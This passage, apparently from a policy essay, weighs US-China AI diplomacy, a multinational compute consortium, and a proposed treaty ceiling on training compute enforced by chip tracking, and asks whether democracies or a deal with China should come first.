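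The American government has not linked the two either. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, describes a choice between bargaining over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts that Washington will end up in between. That middle course may be the worst one for making a threat, because Beijing could not tell which restrictions were negotiable.

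It is also unclear how much a threat would hurt. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that supply chains rerouted around earlier American tariffs, and that China controls roughly 70% of the world's rare earth supply and has already restricted exports once. Chips give Washington more leverage than tariffs do, but perhaps not for long. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as China tried to build its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

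Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) would keep safety out of the bargaining altogether, writing in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips". Thorbecke cites a fear, expressed by a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster, that safety talks are another way to contain the country. Keeping safety separate is good advice for a hotline or an exchange of test methods, which require little of either side and help both. But a limit on training would require China to give up a great deal, and it is hard to see why China would accept one without getting something back.

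The terms also have to bind the United States. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. If the American limits were looser than the Chinese ones, this would be the kind of deal that Salib and Goldstein expect China to reject. Brookings doubts that the US-China dialogue should resemble an arms control negotiation.

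### A project open to any state

Countries other than the two leading powers could also build together. In an ambitious version, France, Britain and the EU would found an organisation that any state could join, whatever its form of government. Members would put most of their frontier computing power in a few secure facilities. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France and West Germany placed the raw materials of war under a common authority after 1951. Both the organisation and each member could see what was being trained and stop it.

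This design addresses the danger of a single trustee, because no one government would control the models. It would also offer China a vote on equal terms, which no democracies-first strategy does. Ryan's proposed UN process on verification could supply its inspection rules.

The founders are weak, however. Europe has little computing power, and its strongest source of leverage, ASML's lithography machines, depends on American parts. Some supporters therefore want the members to announce in advance that they would sabotage any outside project that crossed a danger line. But a European threat against American or Chinese data centres would be even less credible than the superpowers' threats against each other, and carrying it out would be reckless.

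If neither the United States nor China joined, the project might become a third contender, and in the racing model extra teams usually raise the danger. It could still be worth having if it made its members less dependent by giving them a decent AI model that neither superpower could switch off, but it would not decide who builds at the frontier.

### A ceiling for everyone

The strictest rule would bar everyone from building AI above a set level until it is safe to continue. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that campaigns against superintelligence, published a detailed draft of such an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it, and its limits would apply regardless of regime type.

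The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations (a million billion billion) and requires monitoring of runs that use between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using existing models, but the limit on new ones is severe. Training DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, took about three times the permitted amount.

Inspectors would enforce the limit by tracking chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would carry out about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and would need five years to reach the banned level.

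Better algorithms would weaken this protection. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, which is close to some estimates for language models, after three years a legal run could achieve what today takes 27 times as much computing. The draft therefore also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence. This ban is probably the weakest part of the plan, because finding out what a few dozen researchers are working on is much harder than counting chips.

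*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China negotiate a cap on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. This proposal is cruder, but it would need less inspection because satellites can see large construction sites and power lines. However, Beijing would recognise that equal caps on power would leave China behind, because American chips do more work per unit of electricity.

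A common ceiling on frontier AI avoids the question of who deserves to build it, but delays the benefits for everyone. Somebody would also have to decide when to raise the ceiling. If the United States and China both had to agree, either could block the other for years, and the rest of the world would have to wait for two governments it had not chosen.

### Which step should come first?

A coalition of democracies could adopt several of these rules itself. It could write a conduct test into its charter, or observe a ceiling and invite China to do the same. It would only have to give up a permanent lead, because a mutual ceiling lets the follower catch up. The harder disagreement is about what should come first. Amodei prefers to start with the democracies, while his critics think that would make a settlement with China harder to reach.

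There is a strong practical argument for Amodei's order. The US government cannot promise China a limit that it has no legal power to impose on American companies, so domestic law has to come before an agreement with China or at the same time. Allies could also test inspections on one another and fix the faults before asking a rival to accept them. And China has joined a system with rules written largely by rich democracies before. It applied to join the world trading system in 1986 and negotiated over those rules until it was admitted in 2001.

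But those democracies wanted China's market, and nobody had set up the club to hold China back. AI companies also don't expect to have 15 years. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 followed the opposite order. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled it in less than two weeks of talks, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and then opened it to everyone. More than 100 states signed. China refused because it saw the treaty as a way to keep latecomers out, and it tested its first bomb the next year. So rivals can agree quickly once they are frightened enough, but a country will stay out if it expects the deal to keep it in an inferior position.

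It may also be better to approach Beijing early, because American chips give Washington more bargaining power now than they will once China makes good ones. Companies may be waiting for governments, too. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that key groups may not take pacing seriously until Washington or Beijing signals that it is at least possible. It argues that this requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust.

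The two orders conflict over chips much more than over safety. Testing standards, inspections and a legal power to stop a training run would all be useful in a later treaty with China, but tighter chip controls with no stated way to end them threaten that treaty. A coalition that wanted both the controls and a treaty could publish which controls it would lift and what inspections it would need in return.

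It could also make its offer by pausing first, briefly. Supporters of a lead would object that China could use the pause to catch up and then walk away, and a six-month pause would give up nearly all of a seven-month lead. A two-month pause would use less than a third of that lead and might be long enough to find out whether Beijing would let the first inspectors in.
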